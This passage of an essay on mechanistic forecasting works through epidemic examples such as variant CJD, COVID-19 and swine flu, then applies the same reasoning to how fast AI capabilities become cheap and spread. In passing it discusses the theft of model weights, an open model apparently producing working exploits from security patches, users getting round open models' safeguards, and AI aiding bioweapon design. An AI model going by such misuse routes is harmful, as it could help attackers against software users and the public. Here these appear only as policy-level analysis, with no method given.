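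The reasoning behind drugs for irregular heartbeat failed the first standard because it covered only some of the relevant mechanisms. Irregular beats after a heart attack are a sign of danger and the drugs suppressed them, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. In controlled trials, the drugs proved useless or harmful. Howick cites an estimate that they killed more people each year than died in action in the whole Vietnam War.

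Howick's example of good mechanistic reasoning is radiotherapy for large goitres, swellings of the thyroid gland that can press on the windpipe. Radiotherapy shrinks goitres, and a smaller obstruction makes breathing easier. A later trial confirmed this, and Howick questions whether it was ethical to run one. The argument has only two steps, so it is less likely to fail than a longer one. If each step in a chain has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a two-step argument holds 81% of the time and a five-step argument 59%. The case for the treatment also relied on earlier clinical studies, which had shown that it was generally safe.

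Agreement with past data is not always enough reason to trust a mechanism. Oestrogen lowers blood fats, which should prevent heart disease, and studies of thousands of women found that those who took it after menopause lived longer. A large randomised trial in 2002 then found that women who took it were more likely to die of heart disease and stroke. In the earlier studies, women who did not take hormones had also been more likely to die by homicide. Hormones are very unlikely to prevent homicide, so the two groups had evidently differed in other ways.

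Researchers still disagree about how far to trust mechanisms outside the setting where they were studied. In *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) warn that knowledge of a mechanism is often incomplete. *Mechanisms Matter* replies that even firm supporters of trials use mechanisms to judge whether a result will apply elsewhere. Forecasters of a new crisis have no trial to rely on, so they need to ask which missing parts of the mechanism could change the forecast. In the first weeks of an epidemic there are few such parts, because every new infection has to come from an earlier one or from an animal.

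### Condition 2: The parameters can be measured early, from the case itself

In 1996 British doctors identified a fatal brain disease, variant Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease (variant CJD), in unusually young patients. People caught it by eating beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease". Forecasters understood roughly how the epidemic would unfold, but they did not know the incubation period, which was longer than the time that had passed since most people ate the beef.

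They could count the cases so far and divide by the share of incubation periods that should already have ended:

total cases = cases so far / share expected by now.

By the end of 1997 there had been 23 British cases. The table assumes, for simplicity, that everyone caught the disease in 1989. It also assumes that incubation periods follow a log-normal distribution, a curve with a long upper tail, and that their spread relative to their average matches researchers' current estimates.

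| Average incubation period | Share of cases expected within 8 years | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 9% | 250 |
| 15 years | 1.7% | 1,400 |
| 20 years | 0.08% | 30,000 |

All three totals fit the same 23 cases. Published projections were just as uncertain. *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) reports that a 2002 paper gave a range of 50 to 150,000 deaths. The incubation period was unknown, and so was whether BSE had infected British sheep, a possibility the 2002 paper also considered.

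Britain has had 178 cases of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, and the last known patient died in 2016. In *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025) put the average incubation period at about 12 years for people with the genetic type found in nearly all patients. They could estimate it because the epidemic in that group is essentially over. As late as 2010, another team forecast a median of 390 further cases, with an interval from 84 to 3,000, but fewer than ten followed. When Roberts and colleagues fit their own model only to cases up to 2006, it underestimates later cases, predicting about 7 for 2007 to 2023 when there were 18.

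Direct tests for infection were also inconclusive. Surveys of stored appendixes found abnormal prion protein, a sign of infection, in about one in 2,000 to 4,000 samples, which would mean roughly 15,000 to 30,000 infected people across Britain. But some of the positive samples dated from before BSE appeared, so it is unclear what the surveys measured.

COVID-19 was much easier to measure because people fell ill about five days after infection. But adding detail to a model can make measurement harder again. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* points out that models that simulate individual people can have hundreds of parameters, while the data consist of admissions, cases and deaths. Many combinations of parameters fit those data equally well.

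### Condition 3: The parameters stay stable or change by a known rule

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the models that governments used to choose economic policies. The models summarised how people had behaved under earlier policies, but a new policy can change that behaviour. For example, unemployment may have usually fallen when inflation rose. If a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers and firms will come to expect it and adjust wages and prices, and the old relationship will no longer hold.

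*On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) connects this argument, known as the Lucas critique, to epidemic forecasts, which can also change people's behaviour.

The best-known example is *Report 9*, which Imperial College published on 16 March 2020. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) simulated the spread of COVID-19 through homes, schools, workplaces and the wider community, assuming an R₀ of 2.4 and a death rate of 0.9% among infected people. They estimated that if nobody responded to the epidemic, which they called "unlikely", the virus would infect 81% of the population and kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Britain went into lockdown a week later, so the estimate of 510,000 deaths could not be tested.

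Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* gives a later estimate of the lives such measures saved. This estimate can't confirm the earlier figure, because the researchers compared actual deaths with the number their own model predicted would have occurred without any measures. If a model overestimates deaths without a lockdown, it will also overestimate the lives a lockdown saved.

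*Report 9* also included scenarios that were closer to what happened. Its strongest package combined case isolation, household quarantine, distancing for everyone and school closures. With that package, the report projected between 5,600 and 48,000 deaths in Great Britain over two years, depending on R₀ and how soon the measures began. The official British toll had already reached 75,346 by the end of 2020. This comparison is not a clean test either, because Britain imposed and lifted its measures on a different schedule.

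A changing parameter is less of a problem if it follows a rule. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, fitted four models to deaths in 20 American states and districts during the first wave of COVID-19. One held transmission constant, and the others reduced it as deaths rose. In the simplest of these,

β(t) = β₀ × e^(−ζ × deaths per day),

where β is the transmission rate, β₀ is its starting value and ζ measures how strongly people react. The models with a reaction fitted better in at least 18 of the 20 places. The constant model made two errors, because it could explain the slowdown only by immunity. It underestimated how contagious the virus was and overestimated how many people would eventually catch it.

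Such a rule may also help with forecasting. *Enhancing long-term forecasting* (Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan, 2022) compared 490,210 forecasts of American COVID-19 deaths from 61 models. Curve-fitting models and ensembles did better than ordinary transmission models when forecasting up to a few weeks ahead, as in most of the forecasting contests, but worse beyond four or five weeks. Rahmandad and colleagues then built a simple transmission model in which people cut their contacts as the risk of death rose. It was about as accurate as the best of the other models up to 20 weeks ahead. But they designed it after seeing which kinds of model had done well, and their forecasts stop before the Delta and Omicron variants appeared.

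### Condition 4: The outcome sums many similar events

If 10,000 people catch a disease that kills 1% of them, we expect 100 deaths, and chance alone will rarely move the total by more than 20. Chance matters more in forecasts that depend on a few governments, like Kennedy's for nuclear weapons. If five countries each have a 20% chance of building a bomb, we expect one new nuclear power, but there is a 33% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. These figures assume that the countries decide independently, but a test by one may push its rival to follow.

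Even a base rate drawn from many events is unreliable if one event can outweigh all the others. Taleb and colleagues argue that this is true of pandemics. They cite an analysis of 72 historical epidemics, in which the chance that an epidemic kills more than x people falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α), with α below 1. If α were exactly 1, epidemics ten times as deadly would be a tenth as common, so each tenfold increase in size would add the same amount to the expected toll. With α below 1, each tenfold increase adds more than the one before. The average of past death tolls therefore never converges as more epidemics are included, which makes it almost useless as a base rate for the next pandemic.

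Ioannidis and colleagues object that the 72 epidemics are the most famous in history and that thousands of smaller ones left no record. Taleb and colleagues reply that they chose to study the extremes, and that random samples of 30 of the 72 give similar values of α. Resampling the list can't correct for epidemics missing from it, but leaving out small outbreaks would affect the largest tolls much less than the average.

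They also disagree about how to forecast a new disease once scientists have studied it. Ioannidis and colleagues think that extreme forecasts should then give way to measured ones, while Taleb and colleagues say that the danger of an extreme outcome remains. Measurement deserves more weight here. A virus that kills 0.9% of the people it infects cannot kill half of humanity, however deadly earlier plagues were. Some extra risk remains because viruses mutate and hospitals can run out of beds.

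### Condition 5: Errors in the inputs stay manageable

Suppose a forecaster thinks that cases double every five days, when they really double every four. After t days the forecast will be too low by a factor of

2^(t/4) / 2^(t/5) = 2^(t/20).

The forecast is off by a factor of 2.8 after 30 days and 8 after 60. The error doubles every 20 days, so a forecaster who can tolerate being wrong by a factor of two can forecast at most 20 days ahead.

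Uncertainty about the growth rate also raises the average outcome, as Taleb and colleagues point out. If the doubling time is equally likely to be four days or six, cases will grow either 33,000-fold or 1,000-fold in 60 days, for an average of about 17,000-fold. Using the middle value of five days gives only 4,100-fold.

On 27 March 2020 the American physician Ezekiel Emanuel predicted that US cases would double every four days and reach 100 million in four weeks. That is seven doublings, or 128-fold growth, so he must have started from about 780,000 infections. If cases had doubled every eight days from the same starting point, they would have reached 9 million. The official count four weeks later was about 900,000. Even if doctors had missed nine infections in ten, Emanuel's forecast would still have been more than ten times too high.

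The same uncertainty can matter much less for a different question. Ferguson and colleagues varied R₀ from 2.0 to 2.6. With their average gap of 6.5 days between one infection and the next, that range produces about an 11-fold difference in new infections after 60 days of unchecked growth. But total deaths without any response ranged only from 410,000 to 550,000, because in each case the virus would run out of people to infect. In climate projections, a 20% error in the warming from doubled carbon dioxide produces only a 20% error in the temperature rise, however far ahead the forecaster looks.

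### Did epidemic forecasting fail?

Ioannidis and colleagues argued in June 2020 that forecasting had failed for COVID-19 and had a poor record before it. New York had prepared for a need of up to 140,000 hospital beds, but 18,569 patients were in hospital on 10 April, when demand for intensive care was starting to fall. A Massachusetts General Hospital model predicted more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of the state's reopening, but 896 people died. In 2009, swine flu modelling had projected between 3,100 and 65,000 British deaths, but the official count was 457.

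They blamed poor data, the assumption that everyone mixes equally, and small errors that grow exponentially. They also criticised modellers for counting COVID-19 deaths but not the harm from lockdowns. They did not want to abandon forecasting, and one of them admitted to failed forecasts of his own. Later evidence partly supports them. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of the models that forecast cases did worse than assuming no change, though models that forecast deaths did better against a similar baseline.

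The main reply is that many of the failed figures were scenarios rather than forecasts. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* notes that modellers calculated the enormous death tolls by assuming that nobody would intervene. England's Chief Medical Officer described the figure of 65,000 swine flu deaths as a "reasonable worst case", but the headline of Laurance (2009), *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu*, left that out. That many people would die if 30% of Britain's 62 million people fell ill and 0.35% of those died. Pandemic planning guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) warns that high rates of illness and death are unlikely to occur together. The BBC's *Swine flu death estimate lowered* reports that advisers later cut the worst case to 19,000.

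This reply is fair for the 65,000 figure but doesn't explain why the lowest figure, 3,100, was also seven times too high. Undercounting may explain much of the gap. Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* cites a CDC estimate of 12,000 swine flu deaths in the United States, equivalent to about 2,400 in a population the size of Britain's.

No outcome can prove a worst case wrong if the worst case has no probability attached, which is also a weakness. British planners had long prepared for a flu pandemic with up to 750,000 deaths. *The 2009 influenza pandemic* (Hine, 2010), the official review of the swine flu response, recommended that a working group re-examine how the government calculated such scenarios. If planners had put a 1% chance on more than 65,000 deaths, ministers could have weighed the cost of preparing, and researchers could have scored the estimate along with many others like it.

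Ioannidis and colleagues feared that modellers would blame every wrong forecast on the public's response. This concern is reasonable, but some forecasts cover too short a period for a response to affect the outcome. IHME's model often got the next day's deaths wrong, and no change in behaviour could have caused that.

Critics can also judge a forecast too early. On 10 June, Ashish Jha of Harvard said that American deaths would pass 200,000 in September. Ioannidis and colleagues listed this among doubtful forecasts, noting that daily deaths had since fallen below the number he had assumed. Daily deaths then rose again, and the total passed 200,000 on 22 September.

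### Counting the alarms that failed

Mechanisms look more reliable than they are if we remember only the warnings that came true. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. He reasoned that a population growing by a steady percentage would outrun the food supply. The world's population did double over the next four decades or so, but food production grew faster, thanks to fertiliser, irrigation and new varieties of wheat and rice. Famines killed far fewer people than he had predicted. His argument failed the third condition because crop yields did not stay near their old levels. Farmers in Mexico and India were already planting the new varieties when the book appeared.

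Suppose that 10 of 100 possible disasters happen, and that forecasters reasoning from mechanisms warn of 9 of those 10 but also of 20 of the 90 that never happen. Someone who studies only the disasters will conclude that the method is right 90% of the time, but a new warning has only a 31% chance of being right, because only 9 of the 29 warnings came true.

Counting only failures is just as misleading. The blog post *So the real scandal is* quotes a critic's list of failed predictions attributed to Ferguson, including up to 150 million deaths from bird flu, which killed 282 people between 2003 and 2009. The list is mostly upper limits and worst cases, and it leaves out the Imperial group's successes, such as its estimate of Wuhan's hidden outbreak and its forecast that Zika would fade. A fair count would include every published forecast of this kind, with its stated probability and assumptions.

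The same objection applies to the five conditions, because they come from cases whose outcomes were already known. We should trust them more if they also separate good forecasts from bad ones in new cases.

### A procedure for forecasters

A forecaster should start by calculating an answer from the mechanism, using a range for each input. On 5 March 2020, for example, COVID-19 cases outside China were doubling every 3.7 days. If China's total stayed fixed, doubling times between 3 and 4.5 days would give 230,000 to 550,000 cases worldwide by 20 March.

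The next step is to check this against a base rate. Most new outbreaks fade, so the two methods gave different forecasts. Before overriding the base rate, a forecaster needs a specific reason, like Meehl's broken leg. Here, cases were already growing in dozens of countries that lacked China's strict controls. Without such a reason, the forecast should move towards the base rate.

The forecaster should then widen the range for each condition that fails. The right adjustment depends on the condition.

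| Condition that fails | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| 1. A missing part could reverse the result | Rely mainly on the base rate, since varying the known inputs cannot reveal a missing one |
| 2. A parameter is unmeasured | Show the result for every plausible value |
| 3. A parameter may change | Make a forecast for each likely response, and give each response a probability |
| 4. A few decisions or extreme events dominate | Give probabilities for separate outcomes instead of one expected total |
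| 5. Errors grow too fast | Forecast a shorter period |

Past errors give some idea of how much to widen the range, though there is no standard figure. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* reports that 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the actual counts during the growth phases of three waves. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on the forecasts, the intervals should have been about three times as wide. On 5 March 2020 the third condition was the main concern, because governments and the public were starting to react. Allowing for a doubling time of six days would have lowered the bottom of the range to about 165,000, but most of the range would still have been above 200,000.

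Finally, the forecaster should name an observation that would overturn the forecast. On 5 March 2020, a doubling time of more than five days outside China would have done so, because it would have pointed to a total below 200,000. With variant CJD, the clearest sign that the epidemic would stay small was a peak in yearly cases. Cases did not peak until 2000, so forecasters in 1997 had no quick way to rule out the larger totals.

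## How fast AI capabilities become cheap and who obtains them

Forecasters can apply the five conditions to questions about AI that are still open. The best-measured process in the field is the falling cost of training a model to a given level of performance. This trend helps predict *capability spread*, in which a capability moves from the first system that has it to cheap or openly available ones. It is much less useful for predicting *proliferation*, the growth in the number of actors who can build, obtain or run a system with that capability.

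The price of an AI capability and who has access to it can change independently. If a company learns to train its model for a tenth of the price and keeps the method secret, the capability becomes cheaper but nobody new obtains it. If the company instead publishes the model's *weights*, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, anyone with enough hardware can run it the next day, although training is no cheaper than before.

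### Why training gets cheaper

Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations, known as *compute*, on specialised chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give two reasons why the cost of a fixed level of performance falls. Better chips provide more calculations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer calculations. The two gains multiply:

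yearly fall in cost = gain from chips × gain from algorithms.

They report that the calculations a dollar could buy on AI chips doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021, or grew 1.4-fold a year. The compute needed to classify images at a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a 2.5-fold improvement each year. Together, these trends imply that costs fell 3.6-fold a year, or about 160-fold in four years. The actual cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell at least 200-fold, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, so the calculation was roughly right.

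Progress in language models is harder to measure because new models soon get nearly full marks on any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 38 tests into a single scale and placed 179 models on it. They then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F is the compute used to train it, k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family shared the same data and algorithms. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of

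e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The weak point is k, the yearly savings factor, because estimates of it vary widely. The three Llama families give factors of 4, 5 and 20, and their 95% intervals together run from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues got a factor of 9, with a range from 3 to 40, when they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates from 3 to 60. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the gain from chips much lower, at about 1.3 times a year.

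Researchers also disagree about what drives the algorithmic savings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it estimates to two changes: the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both save more in larger training runs. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year, so efficiency seemed to improve steadily with time, but much of the improvement may have come from larger training runs. If so, small developers gain less than the overall rate suggests, and that rate will drop if compute stops growing. These findings extrapolate from experiments to much larger models.

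### From $500 million to $5 million

The time until a capability fits a given budget is

years = ln(cost now / budget) / ln(yearly fall in cost).

Suppose that training a model with some capability costs $500 million and a smaller developer can spend $5 million. The cost must fall 100-fold, which takes about 4.2 years if it falls threefold a year and 2 years if it falls tenfold. The table repeats the calculation for several estimates of algorithmic progress, assuming a 1.3-fold yearly gain from chips.

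| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly fall in cost | Years to reach $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 1.3-fold | 17.6 |
| 3 | 3.9-fold | 3.4 |
| 6 | 7.8-fold | 2.2 |
| 9 | 11.7-fold | 1.9 |
| 50 | 65-fold | 1.1 |

The starting cost affects the wait much less than the rate does. If the model really cost $1 billion, the wait at the sixfold rate would be only four months longer.

These figures cover only the final training run. A developer also needs skilled staff, data, money for failed experiments, and the improved algorithms, which leading companies increasingly keep to themselves. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. A small developer working alone could therefore take longer than the table suggests. But few developers have to work alone, so for most of them the calculated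 delay is better read as an upper limit.

### Shortcuts past the cost

The simplest way to obtain an AI capability cheaply is to wait for someone with a large budget to publish a model's weights. Anyone can download and run such an *open-weight model*, so its users pay for hardware and electricity but not for training.

A developer can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called *distillation*. The stronger model's answers serve as worked examples, so the developer can skip much of the research and trial and error that went into producing them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models this way.

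Distillation may copy some skills better than others. In July 2026, a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American governments' AI institutes, found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was far behind the leading models at hacking (*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*). Its general capabilities were only about three months behind. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. If the stronger models refused most requests for help with hacking, their answers would contain few examples for Kimi K3 to learn from.

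Theft is the third route. Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, states or terrorist groups could steal the weights of a leading model. The thief would pay nothing for training, so trends in training costs cannot predict when a theft might happen.

Data from the research group Epoch AI suggest that developers can catch up using less compute through shortcuts such as distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. The two models have similar scores on Epoch's index of general capability, but Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about an eleventh of the compute. If better algorithms reduced the compute needed sixfold each year, an 11-fold reduction would take about 16 months. Distillation could explain the difference, but so could an inefficient training run at OpenAI or an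 error in the estimate of GPT-5's compute, which Epoch labels speculative.

A comparison over a longer period fits the measured rates better. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after the original GPT-4, outscored it with about a sixth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed fell at least 2.8-fold a year.

### How far behind open models are

In the latest measurement, from 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026) compared the leading open models with *closed models*, which people can use only through a service the developer controls (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

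Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, up from three months for January 2023 to October 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026, but only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report.

Some of this variation comes from comparing different models, but estimates for a single model differ almost as much. The Chinese company Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compares its own results with the company's claims. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested the model's hacking skills. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

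| Source | Skill tested | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | General | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | General | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Longer hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

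One reason for the disagreement is that developers can train their models to do well on public tests. On a public test of software engineering, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 79%. On a test that CAISI kept private, they scored 44% and 60%. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

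Private tests can make open models look further behind than they are. Testers often run open models through outside companies to keep the questions secret, and faults in those companies' services can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to one of the private mathematics tests, which could have raised its models' scores.

The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI counts an open model as level with an older closed model unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If it required the open model to score higher, the average lag would be six months instead of four. The date of measurement also affects the result, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December.

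These figures exclude unreleased closed models, so the lag behind the best existing models is probably longer.

For a forecaster worried about misuse, the date when a particular capability becomes available matters more than how far open models lag behind the frontier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that in October 2026 the best open model at hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 could nevertheless turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

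A model with open weights isn't necessarily cheap to run. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its download page. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, or nearly 90 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Smaller models take longer to match the frontier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards did so within a year. A capability may therefore reach companies with their own servers several months before it reaches people with a single graphics card.

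### A trend line that reached zero

Around June 2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to open models' shrinking lag behind the best closed models on one benchmark. The line, when extended, reached zero around 3 December, which would mean an open model had caught up. Doubleword, an AI company, was partly joking and warned that one benchmark did not give a complete picture.

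Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on exactly that date. A forecast of no change would have been much more accurate. In mid-June, yaroslavvb's figure for GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months, or about 103 days, only ten days more than the December result. The comparison is approximate because the two measurements used different Artificial Analysis indices.

Distillation can shorten the lag between open models and the leaders but can't eliminate it, because a developer can copy a stronger model's outputs only after that model exists. To eliminate the lag, an open developer would have to match the leaders through its own research and spending, which was a reason to doubt that the trend line would continue to zero. The trend also depended on which data were used, since the LessWrong analysis found that the gap had been smallest in January 2025 and had grown since then.

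### Why the leaders stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues explain why small developers may not catch up with large ones, even though capabilities become cheap so quickly. Greater efficiency has an *access effect*, which lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a *performance effect*, which lets each developer achieve more with the same budget. The richest developers benefit from the performance effect too, so they can move ahead while others reach the level the richest had before.

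Ho and colleagues' equation shows how both effects can happen at once. If two developers have the same algorithms, b cancels out and the gap between them is

C(large) − C(small) = k × ln(F(large) / F(small)).

With k at 0.168, a developer with 100 times as much compute as another leads by 0.77 points, about three-quarters of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Better algorithms raise both developers' scores without changing this gap. The leading models were improving by 0.55 points a year, so the lead equals about 17 months of progress.

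In practice, the gap between leading companies and others can widen. Pilz and colleagues note that leading companies have increased their spending faster than others and keep many of their algorithms secret. The compute for GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million in 2020, while GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. If the largest efficiency gains from better algorithms depend on scale, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues, the same discovery helps a large developer more than a small one.

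The gap between richer and poorer developers can close when extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a richer developer now has little to gain from building a better one. Some dangerous capabilities may also never need a large budget. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon.

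They conclude that large developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, which gives society some time to prepare. For example, a company could use its best model to find and fix software flaws before anyone can use a weaker model to exploit them. This head start helps less where attack is easier than defence. Even a much better model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

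The record since 2023 fits their argument. Open models have kept improving, but their lag behind the leading models on Epoch AI's index has stayed at three to four months. This isn't a strong test, because we would also expect a steady lag if followers were mainly copying the leaders' outputs.

### What companies and governments decide

How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on whether companies keep publishing weights, and they can stop. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in 2023, but Epoch AI's data list its April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through Meta's own service. Alibaba has also kept some of its recent Qwen models closed after publishing earlier ones. The House Homeland Security Committee describes open release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese models, and says the strategy has now reached the stage of making money from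 them. If that is right, Chinese companies may publish fewer of their best models once they have enough customers.

A company can also hold back one capability while releasing the rest. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before publishing the weights. Cutting the data may last longer as a safeguard than training a model to refuse requests, since CAISI notes that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards. But someone with the weights, suitable data and enough hardware could still try to retrain the missing skills.

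Governments can restrict access to chips, as the United States has done since 2022 by limiting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Ho and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much such limits could slow a developer. With constant compute and full access to new algorithms, a developer would still improve by about 0.3 points a year, compared with 0.55 for the leaders. After a year, it would be about five and a half months further behind. Because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain, the added lag could range from one month to ten. The lag would grow every year, though distillation would offset some of the effect.

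Chip limits also affect who can run a model. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro still needs many chips to run it, and far more to run thousands of copies.

Efficiency gains weaken these controls over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that required 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022. If algorithms improve threefold a year, it would need only about 1,100 two years later. If they improve sixtyfold a year, the highest estimate in *The Closing Window*, it would need three. A regulator who monitors only large clusters of chips would have to keep lowering the threshold. *The Closing Window* warns that control through compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

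### How far nuclear weapons are a guide

The need for scarce physical inputs is an important barrier to building both nuclear weapons and advanced AI. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and a leading model requires tens of thousands of advanced chips. Few suppliers can provide these inputs, and the facilities that use them are large enough for outsiders to notice. Capacity alone doesn't determine who acquires either technology, as Kennedy's overestimate of the number of nuclear powers showed.

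The comparison with nuclear weapons stops holding once the first system exists. A country that steals a bomb design must still produce the material for every bomb, but someone who steals or downloads a model's weights has the finished product and can copy it at almost no cost. A company also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, whereas South Africa was able to dismantle its bombs.

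Copying also makes restraint more fragile. Each country that decides against building a bomb keeps the number of nuclear powers down, but one company can give a model's capabilities to everyone with the hardware to run it by publishing the weights. If each of five companies has an independent 20% chance of publishing the weights of a model with some dangerous capability, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If one does, the other four companies' restraint only affects how soon the capability spreads.

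AI companies don't decide independently whether to publish their models. If one publishes, its rivals may feel pressure to follow, and a law or a serious accident could stop several at once. Their motives also differ from those of nuclear states, which have rarely wanted to give bombs away. An AI company can gain customers and influence by giving its model away, so the nuclear record is probably too reassuring as a base rate for AI.

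### Applying the five conditions

The conditions give different answers for the cost of training, the lag of open models and the number of actors who obtain a capability.

| Condition | Cost of training | Lag of open models | Number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No missing part could reverse the result | Mostly met, though secrecy or a lack of data could slow the fall for outsiders | Partly met, since unreleased models and distillation are hard to observe | Not met, since one release or theft can overturn the forecast |
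| 2. Early measurement | Partly met, with estimates of algorithmic gains from 3-fold to 60-fold a year | Met to within several months | Partly met, since the developers are visible but most users are not |
| 3. Stable parameters | Uncertain, since gains may depend on growing compute | Fairly stable since 2023, but dependent on release policy | Not met, since laws and company policies can change quickly |
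| 4. Many similar events | Partly met, since two innovations may explain most past gains | Not met, since a few companies determine the lag | Not met, for the same reason |
| 5. Manageable errors | Met for dates but not for the number of chips | Met, since errors amount to months | Not met, since the total can jump overnight |

The cost calculation is useful as long as the forecaster asks when a capability will fit a budget. Algorithmic gains of threefold and fiftyfold a year give dates only about two years apart in the $500 million example, but they give very different estimates of how many chips a model will need in two years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises the possibility that progress will speed up if AI takes over more of the research, and the forecaster should watch for this too.

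Past frequencies are more useful than the cost calculation for forecasting how long open models will take to match closed ones. Recent measurements of this lag range from about three to ten months, depending mainly on the test. If a closed model first shows a capability in December 2026, a reasonable forecast is that an open model will match it between March and October 2027. Lags on private tests are toward the longer end of the range, and they are probably a better guide to practical work because developers can't prepare for those tests as easily.

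The number of actors is best forecast with separate scenarios, each with a probability. In one, the leading Chinese companies keep publishing their best models, and anyone with a large server has the capability within the year. In another, they stop, and outsiders have to wait until the next-best open developer releases a model with the capability or someone steals one. The clearest sign of the second scenario would be a flagship model from Moonshot, DeepSeek or Z.ai that stays closed for several months after its launch. Judging by Raschka's figures for December 2026, the best remaining open model might then be American and about six months behind instead of three.

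## How fast people and firms adopt AI

A cheap AI model changes little until people use it. *Diffusion* is the adoption and use of a technology by people and organisations, and its well-known mechanism resembles the spread of an infection. The mechanism describes many past technologies well, but we can't yet use it to predict how many firms will end up using AI. It also covers only people's first use of a technology. The economic effect depends on how much they use it afterwards and whether they reorganise their work around it, which has usually taken much longer.

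### Adoption as an infection

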